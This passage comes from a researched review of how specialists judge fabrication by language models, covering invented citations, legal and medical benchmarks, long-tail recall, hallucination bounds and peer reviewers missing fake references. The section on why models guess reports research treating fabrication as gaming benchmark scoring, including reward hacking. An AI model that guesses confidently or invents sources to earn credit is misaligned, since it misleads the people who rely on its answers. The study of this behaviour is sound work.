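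Two features of the design limit the comparison. Specialists judged only one answer to each question, so the systems were judged on different questions. Before the judging began, Malaviya and colleagues also removed the questions that a system had declined to answer. This hides an advantage of retrieval, because a system that declines when it finds nothing suitable avoids a possible fabrication. It also hides a drawback, since the person asking would have received no help.

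Medicine and law had some of the weaker citations. The cited source did not fully support about 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law. Specialists did not rate the source as reliable for about 51% of medical claims, though this includes sources they called "somewhat reliable". These figures don't measure how many claims were false, since a claim can be correct even when the cited source doesn't support it.

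Only one specialist judged each answer, so the labels may reflect personal taste. As a check, Malaviya and colleagues reviewed 60 questions in medicine and 60 in engineering, fields in which some of the team are experts. They agreed with more than 85% of the specialists' judgements on most of the properties.

### What the superconductivity panel missed in the answers

Guo and colleagues tested whether better sources would produce better answers. Their panel chose 15 review articles, and the team gathered the works cited in those articles, plus 28 newer papers. A language model then sorted the collection by title and abstract, which left 1,726 experimental papers.

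Two of the six systems answered from those papers. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents the user supplies, and the other was a system the team built around Gemini 1.5 Flash. The remaining four, ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5, could search the web.

The specialists graded each answer as good (2), acceptable (1) or bad (0) on its balance, completeness, brevity and evidence. NotebookLM scored higher than all five other systems on balance, completeness and evidence, and all 15 differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05 for each). Guo and colleagues conclude that answering from selected literature improves quality.

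Guo and colleagues' statistics support that conclusion less firmly for the custom system they built. Its completeness did not differ significantly from that of any of the four web-based systems. On evidence, NotebookLM's lead over the custom system was much clearer than its lead over ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini, which suggests that the custom system ranked below those three. The custom system had the right papers, and Guo and colleagues blame its weaker performance on its simple method of searching them.

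NotebookLM's high grades for balance, the first criterion, partly reflect the team's instruction to summarise the major points of view. That instruction may also have helped specialists recognise its answers, which they were supposed to grade blind, because NotebookLM tended to list competing perspectives under separate headings.

The panel described several kinds of failure without counting them:

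- **Missing evidence.** The specialists listed ten lines of evidence for a "quantum critical point", a change in a material's state at absolute zero that may explain some of the cuprates' behaviour. The best answers mentioned only a few. The systems missed relevant papers that did not use the phrase, even when those papers were in the collection.
- **Outdated evidence.** Answers cited early results on how electrons pair up in some cuprates, but not the later papers that had overturned them.
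- **Irrelevant citations.** Sensible statements came with references to papers on other materials.
- **Speculation as consensus.** The web-based systems relied on popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and sometimes presented a theorist's conjecture without any caveat. Venugopalan and Kim (2026), in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, single this out as a particular weakness of the systems that used the open web.

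The panel described little outright invention. The most likely example is NotebookLM's statement that neutron scattering, in which physicists fire neutrons at a material, had helped show how electrons pair in one cuprate. The panel said that the technique does not measure that property and that none of the cited references mentions it. NotebookLM had the best grades of any system, and the answer containing this statement got the main point right.

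The omissions could harm a student more than the false claim about neutron scattering. A specialist can read that claim and challenge it, but only someone who already knows the ten lines of evidence will notice that seven are missing. The panel judged the systems unsuitable for serious scholarly work without expert oversight, though several members saw improvement in the text of later models.

### Knowledge that physicists pass on in conversation

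The superconductivity panel could at least compare the answers with published papers. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, is interested in knowledge that may never be published.

In a 2014 study, he sent some of these physicists an article by a physics professor who rejected the standard design of their detectors. The article looked professional, and one physicist remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But they decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few people kept citing one another, and the article resembled older attacks on relativity that the field had stopped taking seriously.

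Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to each other in small groups. Models learn from text, so they should have difficulty recognizing a fringe paper until somebody writes that it is fringe. This would explain how a model can report a bad source faithfully, as the chatbots did with bixonimania.

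However, the gravitational-wave study tested physicists, and Collins and Thorne do not report asking a model about the article. Some of the physicists' reasons also involve signs that appear in print, such as an unknown journal or a group of papers that cite only one another, and Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from these signs. A physicist could test the argument by giving a model several fringe papers and several sound but unusual ones, with the author and journal names removed from half of the copies.

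In their own tests of models, Collins and Thorne used more familiar material. In April 2025 they set the Monty Hall problem in the aftermath of an apocalypse. In the problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the third in the hope of winning a car. Twenty chatbots recommended switching, the standard solution. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne used considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

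The contrast is striking, although Collins and Thorne discarded four other human replies, two of them because they gave no explanation. The chatbots overlooked something but did not fabricate anything. Collins and Thorne argue that models appear to get cleverer mostly because people publish the answers. That is hard to reconcile with one of their own examples, in which Collins had the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this unfamiliar version perfectly, and Collins and Thorne call its success a puzzle.

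In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins describes asking ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books. As far as he could tell, one did not exist, and two were other authors' books with altered titles. A fourth had an error in its title and the wrong date. The result is much like Herb Lin's.

In June 2026 Collins, Thorne and two colleagues published a classification of 13 kinds of failure in language models, with an example of each. Three kinds involve a model's inability to assess its own knowledge, four involve how it deals with people, and six are technical mistakes. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) summarises the explanation behind the classification, which is that people learn as children when to admit they are unsure, whereas models have a "response imperative", a tendency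 to answer even without a reliable basis.

That is a fair description of many fabrications, but a lack of childhood can't explain why some models fabricate less than others, since no model has had one. Models differed widely in how often they rejected the nonsense questions in Arena's test. Malaviya and colleagues found that even the same model, GPT-4, never declined a question when it answered from memory but declined up to 38% when it had to work from fetched pages. The tendency to answer evidently depends a good deal on training and instructions.

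### Changes since 2023

Law shows most clearly how models have changed, partly because the law firm Linklaters has run the same test twice. In *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, senior lawyers mark answers to 50 hard questions from ten areas of practice. Each answer can earn ten marks, including five for substance and three for citations. In 2023 the best model, Google's Bard, averaged 4.4, according to Irish Legal News' *Linklaters tests AI with legal exams to assess reliability*. When the firm tested OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 in early 2025, both were more accurate and gave fewer fictitious or incorrect citations.

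By late 2025 some AI tools were more accurate than practising lawyers at legal research. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) reports a comparison in which the AI tools averaged 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, by nine points on average, particularly where the answer depended on context or on the law of several jurisdictions.

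The three larger studies have no human comparison like this. Peskoff and Stewart asked how the chatbots compared with Wikipedia, but none of the teams gave the same questions to a second specialist, so it is impossible to tell whether 38 poor answers out of 200 is worse than a colleague would have done without preparation.

Performance still depended heavily on the task. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts gave essays by models including o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus an average score of 25.6 out of 100. Supplying the relevant statutes alongside worked examples raised Claude 3 Opus from 30.4 to 37.1, but o3 only from 29.4 to 30.5, so not knowing the text of the law accounted for little of o3's poor performance.

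Invented citations have not declined in the same way as other errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) finds no consistent fall across successive GPT models in the share of legal citations that are hallucinated. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 produced such citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Because that comparison uses the best of several older releases, it does not prove that GPT-5.1 was worse than older models in general. But Illingworth's experience, in which invented references have almost stopped, can't be assumed to hold in law.

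Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. If an older model writes memos with five citations, a newer one writes memos with fifteen, and both invent one citation in ten, the average number of invented citations per memo rises from 0.5 to 1.5. A lawyer who knows the leading cases will recognise fewer of the names and have to look up more of them.

This is a large change from Peskoff and Stewart's study, in which the usual complaint was that answers had no sources. A specialist in 2023 could see at a glance that an answer had no support, but one with fifteen plausible citations takes much longer to judge. *Who Checks the Citations?* notes that lawyers, clerks and judges still do most of this checking by hand.

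Models do even worse when tested without search. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to supply case citations from memory. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of them gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. That figure includes real cases that were the wrong ones, so the rate of fabrication must be lower. The score is also based on published court opinions rather than lawyers' judgements.

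Specialists' judgements of models from 2026 are still scarce. Wizwand's *Legal Question Answering on Competition Law Question Bank Theoretical 1.0 (test)* (2026) lists average expert ratings from May 2026 of 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.4 for GPT-5.5. Two models made for law, LegalGPT and SaulLM-7B, received 2.2 and 1.1. These averages don't show whether experts marked an answer down for inventing a court judgment or for leaving out an exception.

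The shortage is partly due to the time specialists need. Guo and colleagues collected the answers in December 2024 and had them graded in early 2025, but Google's account of the published study appeared only in March 2026, when all six systems were more than a year old.

### Panels in medicine and history

Recent medical studies have had several specialists rate each answer, which reduces the effect of any one rater's personal standards. In *A temporally Anchored Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery*, five surgeons and two dietitians from five countries each rated every answer to 105 questions about weight-loss surgery. They did not know which model had written each answer. The lowest of the five grades was for answers that were factually incorrect or potentially harmful.

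Averaging grades can conceal a fabrication. If six of seven specialists find an answer excellent and give it 5, but the seventh recognises that a cited trial does not exist and gives it 1, the average is still about 4.4, which looks very good. The lowest grade and the reason for it are more informative than the average for finding fabrications.

For *Authoritative Textbook-Augmented Large Language Models for High-Altitude Public Health Medical Education*, 16 experts formed two panels of eight, and each panel discussed an answer before agreeing on a score. In a discussion, a specialist who knows that a trial is fictitious can tell the others, but a confident colleague may also talk someone out of a justified doubt. Recording each person's grade beforehand would show which had happened.

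In *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models*, 16 scientists from seven countries scored the models' answers about subjects such as the use of farming by-products. They shared a rubric but did not train together in applying it, so that their scores would preserve the range of opinion in the field.

History specialists have put much of their effort into the answer key. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), six historians each wrote 100 questions related to China's imperial examinations, drawing on 125 works, including ancient texts and recent research. They also wrote the reference answers sentence by sentence, with citations, and two senior historians checked all the questions. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) uses Poland's school-leaving examination in history, and its human expert is an experienced examiner.

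A key like this can be reused to test new models without another panel. But historians can only include the errors they expect. If a long answer makes all the required points but also invents an official, a marker who follows the key may give it full marks, while a historian of the period could notice the false name.

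## Do models invent more about obscure subjects, and why?

Most of the evidence suggests that models invent more about obscure subjects. The less often a fact appeared in a model's training text, the less likely the model is to recall it. A full explanation also has to cover why models make up an answer when they can't recall a fact, instead of declining to answer.

### Early evidence on rare facts

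In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in two standard question sets. They treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a large model whose training text is public, got 25% of questions right when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

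To check whether rare questions are harder in themselves, the team looked at how people did on them. People who had the background text in front of them scored highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents but barely changed on those that had lost few, because the first version had done badly on them too. Repeated exposure therefore probably causes recall and doesn't just accompany it.

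In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a subject is. They generated 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, two mid-sized models scored 15% and 16%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects.

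Kandpal and colleagues were more positive about size, since larger models did better on rare facts in their tests, but the improvement was very slow. Extending the trend, they estimated that BLOOM, which had 1.76 × 10¹¹ parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), would need more than 10¹⁸ to match people on questions about rare facts.

Both teams measured how often models answered correctly and did not separate abstentions from wrong answers. A wrong birthplace is also usually a real city, so their error rates are not fabrication rates. The error rates do show which subjects a model knows least about, where it has the most missing facts it could invent.

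### The share of facts seen exactly once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, gave a mathematical reason to expect errors on some facts even if the training text is perfect. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, since it follows from the rules of arithmetic.

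The argument depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer questions and can abstain. They define the singleton rate as:

Singleton rate = questions that the training text answers exactly once ÷ all training examples

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. The birthdays of 50 famous people appear 16 times each, and the birthdays of 200 obscure people appear once each. The singleton rate is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%, even though 80% of the people appear only once.

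The link to errors comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. The share of items that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. In the example, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays were not in the model's training text. The model can only guess those dates, and a guess is right about once in 365 times. A model that imitates its training text will still give a date about as often as the text does, so it will be wrong in about 20% of cases.

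The number of facts a model has seen only once matters here because it indicates how many facts are missing from the training data altogether. People sometimes summarise this result as "models hallucinate facts they have seen once", which is not quite right, because a model could remember all 200 of those birthdays.

The exact bound on the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

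Error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples and no miscalibration, the bound is:

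0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 = 0.18

The model will therefore get at least 18% of answers wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this limit. In this example, the best method would get no more than about 20% wrong.

The bound is much less useful for a small field. With 10,000 training examples instead of 100 million, the third term alone is about 0.90, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative, since an error rate can't be below zero. A specialist in a rare disease therefore can't use the formula to predict how often a model will be wrong about that disease.

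### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains some, which should make models fabricate more. The proof also assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and that the answers to other questions give no clue to it. This describes birthdays well but much specialist knowledge badly, because a chemist or a lawyer can often infer a fact from related ones.

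Another assumption is that people ask about each subject as often as it comes up in training, but specialists looking for fabrication don't. In the birthday example, the 20% average combines almost no errors about famous people with errors in almost every answer about people absent from the training data. A specialist who asks only about the second group should expect a far higher error rate.

The assumption of calibration matters most for commercial chatbots. It is reasonable for a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train the model further, a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and avoid errors. GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that all models must hallucinate. They point out that a system with a database and a calculator could answer what it can look up or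 compute and otherwise reply "I don't know".

Kalai and Vempala also doubted that the bound explains invented references, the fabrication that specialists report most often. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and indexes repeat them, so most references should appear more than once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models may lack the capacity to store them all.

Later evidence makes that exception less certain. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) searched two large public training collections for paper titles together with their first authors. Papers with four or fewer citations hardly ever appeared. The search missed entries with different punctuation or capitalization, so the true counts are higher. Even so, many papers may be rarer in training text than Kalai and Vempala supposed.

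Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. The effect was in the predicted direction, but its strength varied with the model and the data, so Miao and Kearns advise against treating the bound as an equation.

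They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made a model overconfident about those facts and reduced its false statements by up to 40%. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, which may remove some protection against fabrication.

### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact fabricates only if it answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of early 2025, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

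Kalai and colleagues blame invented answers on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model knows only that a birthday is in autumn, it has about a 1 in 90 chance of guessing the date, so a guess earns an expected 1/90 of a point, compared with zero for abstaining. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

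Their remedy is to put a penalty in the instructions. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer costs nine points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score is then:

p − 9(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above 0.9, so a model that is less sure does better by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this approach an "open rubric" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*. They want it added to the main tests, because hallucination tests rarely reach the leaderboards that developers compete on.

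The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute. It is still unclear how much of a real chatbot's fabrication comes from the incentive, because the argument includes no experiment that changes how a model is marked during training. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical".

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a way to separate the two causes. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The experiment compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. An honest answer looks different in each case, but a model can recall about equally little in both, so a difference in its behaviour is hard to attribute to ignorance.

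*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a model only computes the next token, so it never chooses between answering and abstaining, and that rewards can change the style of its output but not the need to produce output. However, "I don't know" is also output, and training can make it more likely. When asked whether Jung and Gonen's invented technical terms existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on nearly all of them, so complete ignorance doesn't force a model to make something up.

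Other papers accept the incentive but add causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends it to reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during post-training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to the people whose ratings guide that training, because they tend to prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites a proof that every model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, so it does not rule out a model that abstains when it should.

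Ordinary tests reward guessing equally on famous and obscure subjects, so that incentive can't explain why fabrication varies by topic. Models more often lack the answer when a subject is rare, and their training determines how often they then guess instead of abstaining.

### Authorship and citation counts

Zhong and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked them to name the authors. The papers came from eight scientific fields and ranged from uncited work to papers with thousands of citations. The models could not use search.

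The error rate was the number of wrong or missing names divided by the number of different names across the real list and the model's list. If a paper is by Adams, Baker and Clark, and the model answers Adams, Davis and Evans, four of the five names are wrong or missing, so the error rate is 80%.

| Model | 0–2 citations | Most-cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Over 98% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Over 98% | 36% |
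| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 98% | 17% |

After allowing for field, year and the number of authors, Zhong and colleagues found that each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%. If a model is wrong half the time on papers with a given number of citations, it would be wrong about 39% of the time on papers with twice as many. The lowest group, papers with no more than two citations, made up 37% of the 1.92 million papers from which the team drew its sample.

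These figures overstate how often a chatbot would name false authors on its own, because the prompt required a list of names and did not let the models decline to answer. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average. Attributing a real paper to the wrong person is also less serious than inventing the paper.

In a separate test, GPT-4o had to choose a paper's correct author list from four options. Even for papers with two citations or fewer, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model often stores the information but fails to retrieve it. It may instead associate the researchers with the topic without having stored anything about the paper. Its score did fall when a wrong list included a real collaborator of the first author, but stayed well above chance.

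Zhong and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two open models just before the models began to answer. This activity predicted a paper's citation count much better than the paper's title alone did. A model may therefore carry a signal that a paper is obscure, and training could teach it to abstain in response to that signal.

### Invented references in mental health

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, come closer to measuring fabrication itself. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders, with at least 20 references in each. One review of each disorder was general and the other covered digital treatments. The team then searched for every reference in several databases, and for doubtful ones also checked the journal issue. These are the references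 that did not exist:

| Disorder | General review | Review of digital treatments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

Depression is by far the best known and most studied of the three, and it had the fewest fabrications. Many of the invented references were also hard to spot. Of the 33 that had a DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article.

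Body dysmorphic disorder, an obsessive concern with supposed flaws in one's appearance, fits the pattern less well. It is the least studied of the three disorders, but its overall fabrication rate was almost the same as binge eating's, and the narrower review had a lower rate than the general one. That difference could easily be chance, since there were only 17 references.

The instruction to provide 20 references may also have mattered. Researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder, so it is much easier to find 20 real references for depression than for the other two. GPT-4o gave only 17 for body dysmorphic disorder, and it may have invented fewer because it stopped short of 20.

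A larger problem is that each of the six prompts produced only one review. References in the same review are not independent, because an early error can lead to several invented references. The statistical tests treated all 176 references as independent, so they make the differences look more certain than they are. Running each prompt 20 times would give a much better estimate.

Other studies show that the choice of model can matter as much as the topic. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers neurocritical care, a small specialty that provides intensive care to patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. In that study, 27% of references from GPT and 50% of those from Grok did not exist. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* used 42 mostly broad topics, such as Brexit and Stonehenge. According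 to Linardon and colleagues, 18% of the references from GPT-4 were fabricated and 55% of those from GPT-3.5, which evidently invented many references even on familiar topics.

### Facts on which sources differ

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, give a more favourable picture of recent models. To build their test, ElephantBench, they looked through web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data and picked out facts on which sources disagree. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The test has 1,094 questions about these facts, and 32 models answered them without search.

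The best model, Kimi K3, gave both correct answers to 52.4% of the questions. On most of the others, it gave only one. It gave no accepted answer or included a wrong one on just 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did about as well.

Models were still more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the less common one. They gave both for 39% of questions about people, organisations and events, but for only 6% of those about consumer products. Most developers don't disclose their training text, so Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public collection. Their results are therefore associations and don't prove a cause.

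The low failure rates warrant some caution, because the team kept a question only if authoritative public sources, such as Wikipedia, supported both answers. This rule was necessary for fair marking, but it excluded the facts hardest to find. Also, a model that leaves out a second birth date has omitted a fact, not fabricated one.

### Is a niche question about a rare fact?

In Peskoff and Stewart's study, answers to niche and common questions scored close together, which is surprising if rarity matters this much. This is partly because some of the niche questions called for judgement. Some may also have concerned facts that few outsiders know but that are common in training text.

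For a model, a subject's obscurity depends on how much text connects it with the answer. Most people don't know which drugs were used in an important cancer trial, but those drugs may appear in hundreds of papers.

A famous subject can have rare facts too, as Mother Teresa's second birth date shows. Kandpal and colleagues found that a subject's fame did not help models answer questions about rare facts. When the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject no longer predicted accuracy.

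Models can guess some rare facts, so a correct answer doesn't always show that the model knew the fact. In Mallen and colleagues' test, models could often infer a person's nationality from the name, and when asked about a colour they tended to say red. Specialists can learn more from questions with many plausible answers, such as questions that ask for an exact date or the third author of a paper.

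Specialists can estimate how rare a subject is before they ask a model about it. Citation counts work reasonably well for papers, and page views for subjects with a Wikipedia article. Specialists can also search public collections of training data. Google result counts are less reliable. Zhong and colleagues found 49.3 million results for a paper with no citations, because its title was "Is this tragic or comic".

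### How far larger models and search have narrowed the gap

Larger models now correctly answer far more questions about rare facts than early studies led people to expect. In the Qwen3.5 family, complete failures on ElephantBench fell from 81% for the smallest model to 8.5% for the largest. Kimi K3 has more than a trillion parameters, about a millionth of the number that Kandpal and colleagues projected for BLOOM. The questions are different, so these results don't strictly refute the forecast, but they suggest that better training data and methods have achieved much of what Kandpal and colleagues expected only from size.

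Progress is much less visible for the rarest facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many authorship errors as GPT-4o on the most-cited papers, but both were almost always wrong on papers with two citations or fewer. This fits what Mallen and colleagues expected in 2022, that larger models would reliably recall less popular facts but few of the rarest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o are now at least a year old, and newer models may do better.

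Reasoning before answering also helps some models. It added 14 percentage points to the share of questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave both answers, but slightly lowered that share for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models tested this way.

Search can help more, because a fact that appears on a single page is hard to learn in training but may be easy to look up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right paragraph from Wikipedia, accuracy was highest on the rarest facts, as it had been for people. An ordinary search program also helped most on questions about rare facts, although it was somewhat worse at finding the documents for them. Mallen and colleagues found that search could make large models worse on popular subjects when it returned a misleading passage.

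For a model with search, it matters whether a findable page contains the answer, and much less how often the fact appeared in training. Search still misses paywalled articles, unscanned archives, and the knowledge that Collins's physicists pass on in conversation. When a search finds nothing, the model falls back on memory, and Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary tests still reward it for guessing.

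## Do specialists notice the fabrications put in front of them?

Specialists usually notice when a model gets the substance of their work wrong. They are much worse at spotting invented references, which many don't check unless prompted. Some also mark correct answers wrong.

Much of the evidence comes from the NASA study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, in which experts questioned a system about papers they had written. A small team first used the system's answers to build a list of error types. Ten other experts then judged new answers, once without guidance and once with a checklist based on that list.

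### What experts and a developer saw in the same answers

Two experts on the research team wrote the 68 questions behind the list. One, who works on aeroacoustics (the noise that moving air produces), asked 28 questions about five papers. The other asked 40 about four papers on non-destructive evaluation (testing materials without damaging them). Both commented on every answer. Each then labelled the errors in their own set, and the system's developer, a specialist in language processing, labelled all 68.

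The experts and the developer used 49 different labels between them. Both used 20 of these, including the ones for invented citations and page numbers. Only the experts used another 15, and only the developer used the remaining 14.

Many of the developer's labels concerned the system's errors in extracting information, such as missing figures and tables or referring to the wrong equation. The experts paid more attention to whether an answer would mislead a reader, and to scholarly habits such as correct notation.

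One question, for example, was about how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The system described a test in which 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing. The developer noted that crucial information was missing. The expert knew that the system had left out an earlier, more important test, which had supplied most of the lessons for improving the array. Only the expert marked this as an error in the order of events.

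The label counts make the developer and the experts look more different than they were. The developer's label "Ignored whole section" describes nearly the same fault as the experts' "misleading due to ignoring large sections of paper". The published list has 14 expert labels, not 15, and four of them are praise, such as "accurate" and "thorough". The developer also worked from the experts' written comments, so the comparison can't show what a developer would have found alone.

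### Judging answers without and with a checklist

The team merged the labels into 20 error types and turned most of them into a checklist. The ten new experts had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each spent a two-hour session thinking aloud while reading, for the first time, the answers to their own twelve questions.

They began with an unprimed evaluation, in which they pointed out whatever seemed wrong to them. A primed evaluation followed, with the checklist in hand. One of its questions asked whether all the information in a citation was correct, including the authors, year, title and DOI. These are the numbers of experts who reported some of the errors:

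| Error | Unprimed | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Getting details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Inventing numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| Inventing page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Fabricating all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

All ten experts noticed misinterpretations without prompting and none did with the checklist, so the right-hand column evidently leaves out errors that an expert had already reported.

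The last row matters most to anyone who relies on specialists to find fabrications. Nine of the ten did not report a fabricated citation until they were asked about citations. The one who reported it without being asked may have found it by luck. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe an expert who happened to see a mistake in their own name, although elsewhere they write that one expert checked citations deliberately.

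The figure of eight is uncertain because Martin-Boyle and colleagues identify only five experts in the text who found fabricated citation details with the checklist, and they don't explain the difference. The increase is large whether the number is five or eight.

The experts were also reading the answers for a second time, so they might have noticed more even without a checklist. But they caught few more of the other errors in the table on that reading, which suggests that the question about citations is why they noticed more. A stronger test would have half the experts reread the answers without a checklist.

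The study doesn't give a detection rate either, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues don't report the total number of fabricated citations. An expert whose answers contained no full citations had no fabricated ones to find.

These experts took care to check numbers, tables and equations against their papers, and some looked up whether the system had cited the right section. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that many didn't know models invent citations, and that checking citations takes too long. The experts had two hours for twelve answers, which left ten minutes to judge each answer twice.

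Expertise probably also helps more in catching false claims than false citations. A physicist can reject a false claim about optics from memory, but few people remember the page numbers of a colleague's papers. This may be why a neuroscientist in Peskoff and Stewart's study rated an answer completely accurate although it named an article nobody could find.

### Errors that were not on the checklist

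In the unprimed evaluation, experts reported invented equations, false technical content and false statements about the wider field, none of which were on the team's checklist.

When one expert asked what a diffractive optic is, the system answered that it modifies light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". All four are real processes, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction, as its name indicates. The answer would probably have convinced someone from another field.

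A checklist contains only errors its makers have already seen, so it makes sense to start with an unprimed evaluation and then add any new kinds of error to the list.

Specialists may also be too generous when a model abstains. One expert called the system's refusal to estimate numbers from a figure "a very virtuous response". But the system told another expert that a paper did not provide specific numerical results, even though they were in a table on page 8. That expert knew about the table, but a reader who didn't would probably have taken the answer as honest.

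The system ran on Mixtral, a small and now old model, but the study's findings about people should still hold, because a false DOI looks the same whichever model wrote it. Specialists may be less watchful with a newer model if it seldom gets the science wrong, because they would have less reason to doubt its references. However, all ten experts worked in science and engineering, and historians or lawyers, who handle sources differently, might do better.

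### Invented references in peer review

Peer reviewers also miss invented references, even in AI research, where they have good reason to expect them. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that the leading AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

Some of the citations had placeholder names as authors, such as "John Smith and Jane Doe" and "Firstname Lastname and Others". Readers need no expertise to doubt these, so the reviewers probably hadn't read the reference lists closely.

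Some fabricated references were much harder to detect. One listed nine researchers who had published together in 2020, but gave the wrong title, volume and pages. Knowledge of the field could be a disadvantage, because familiar names make a reference look right. Another had a valid identifier that led to a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reviewer who clicked the link and saw a paper open might not have checked the details.

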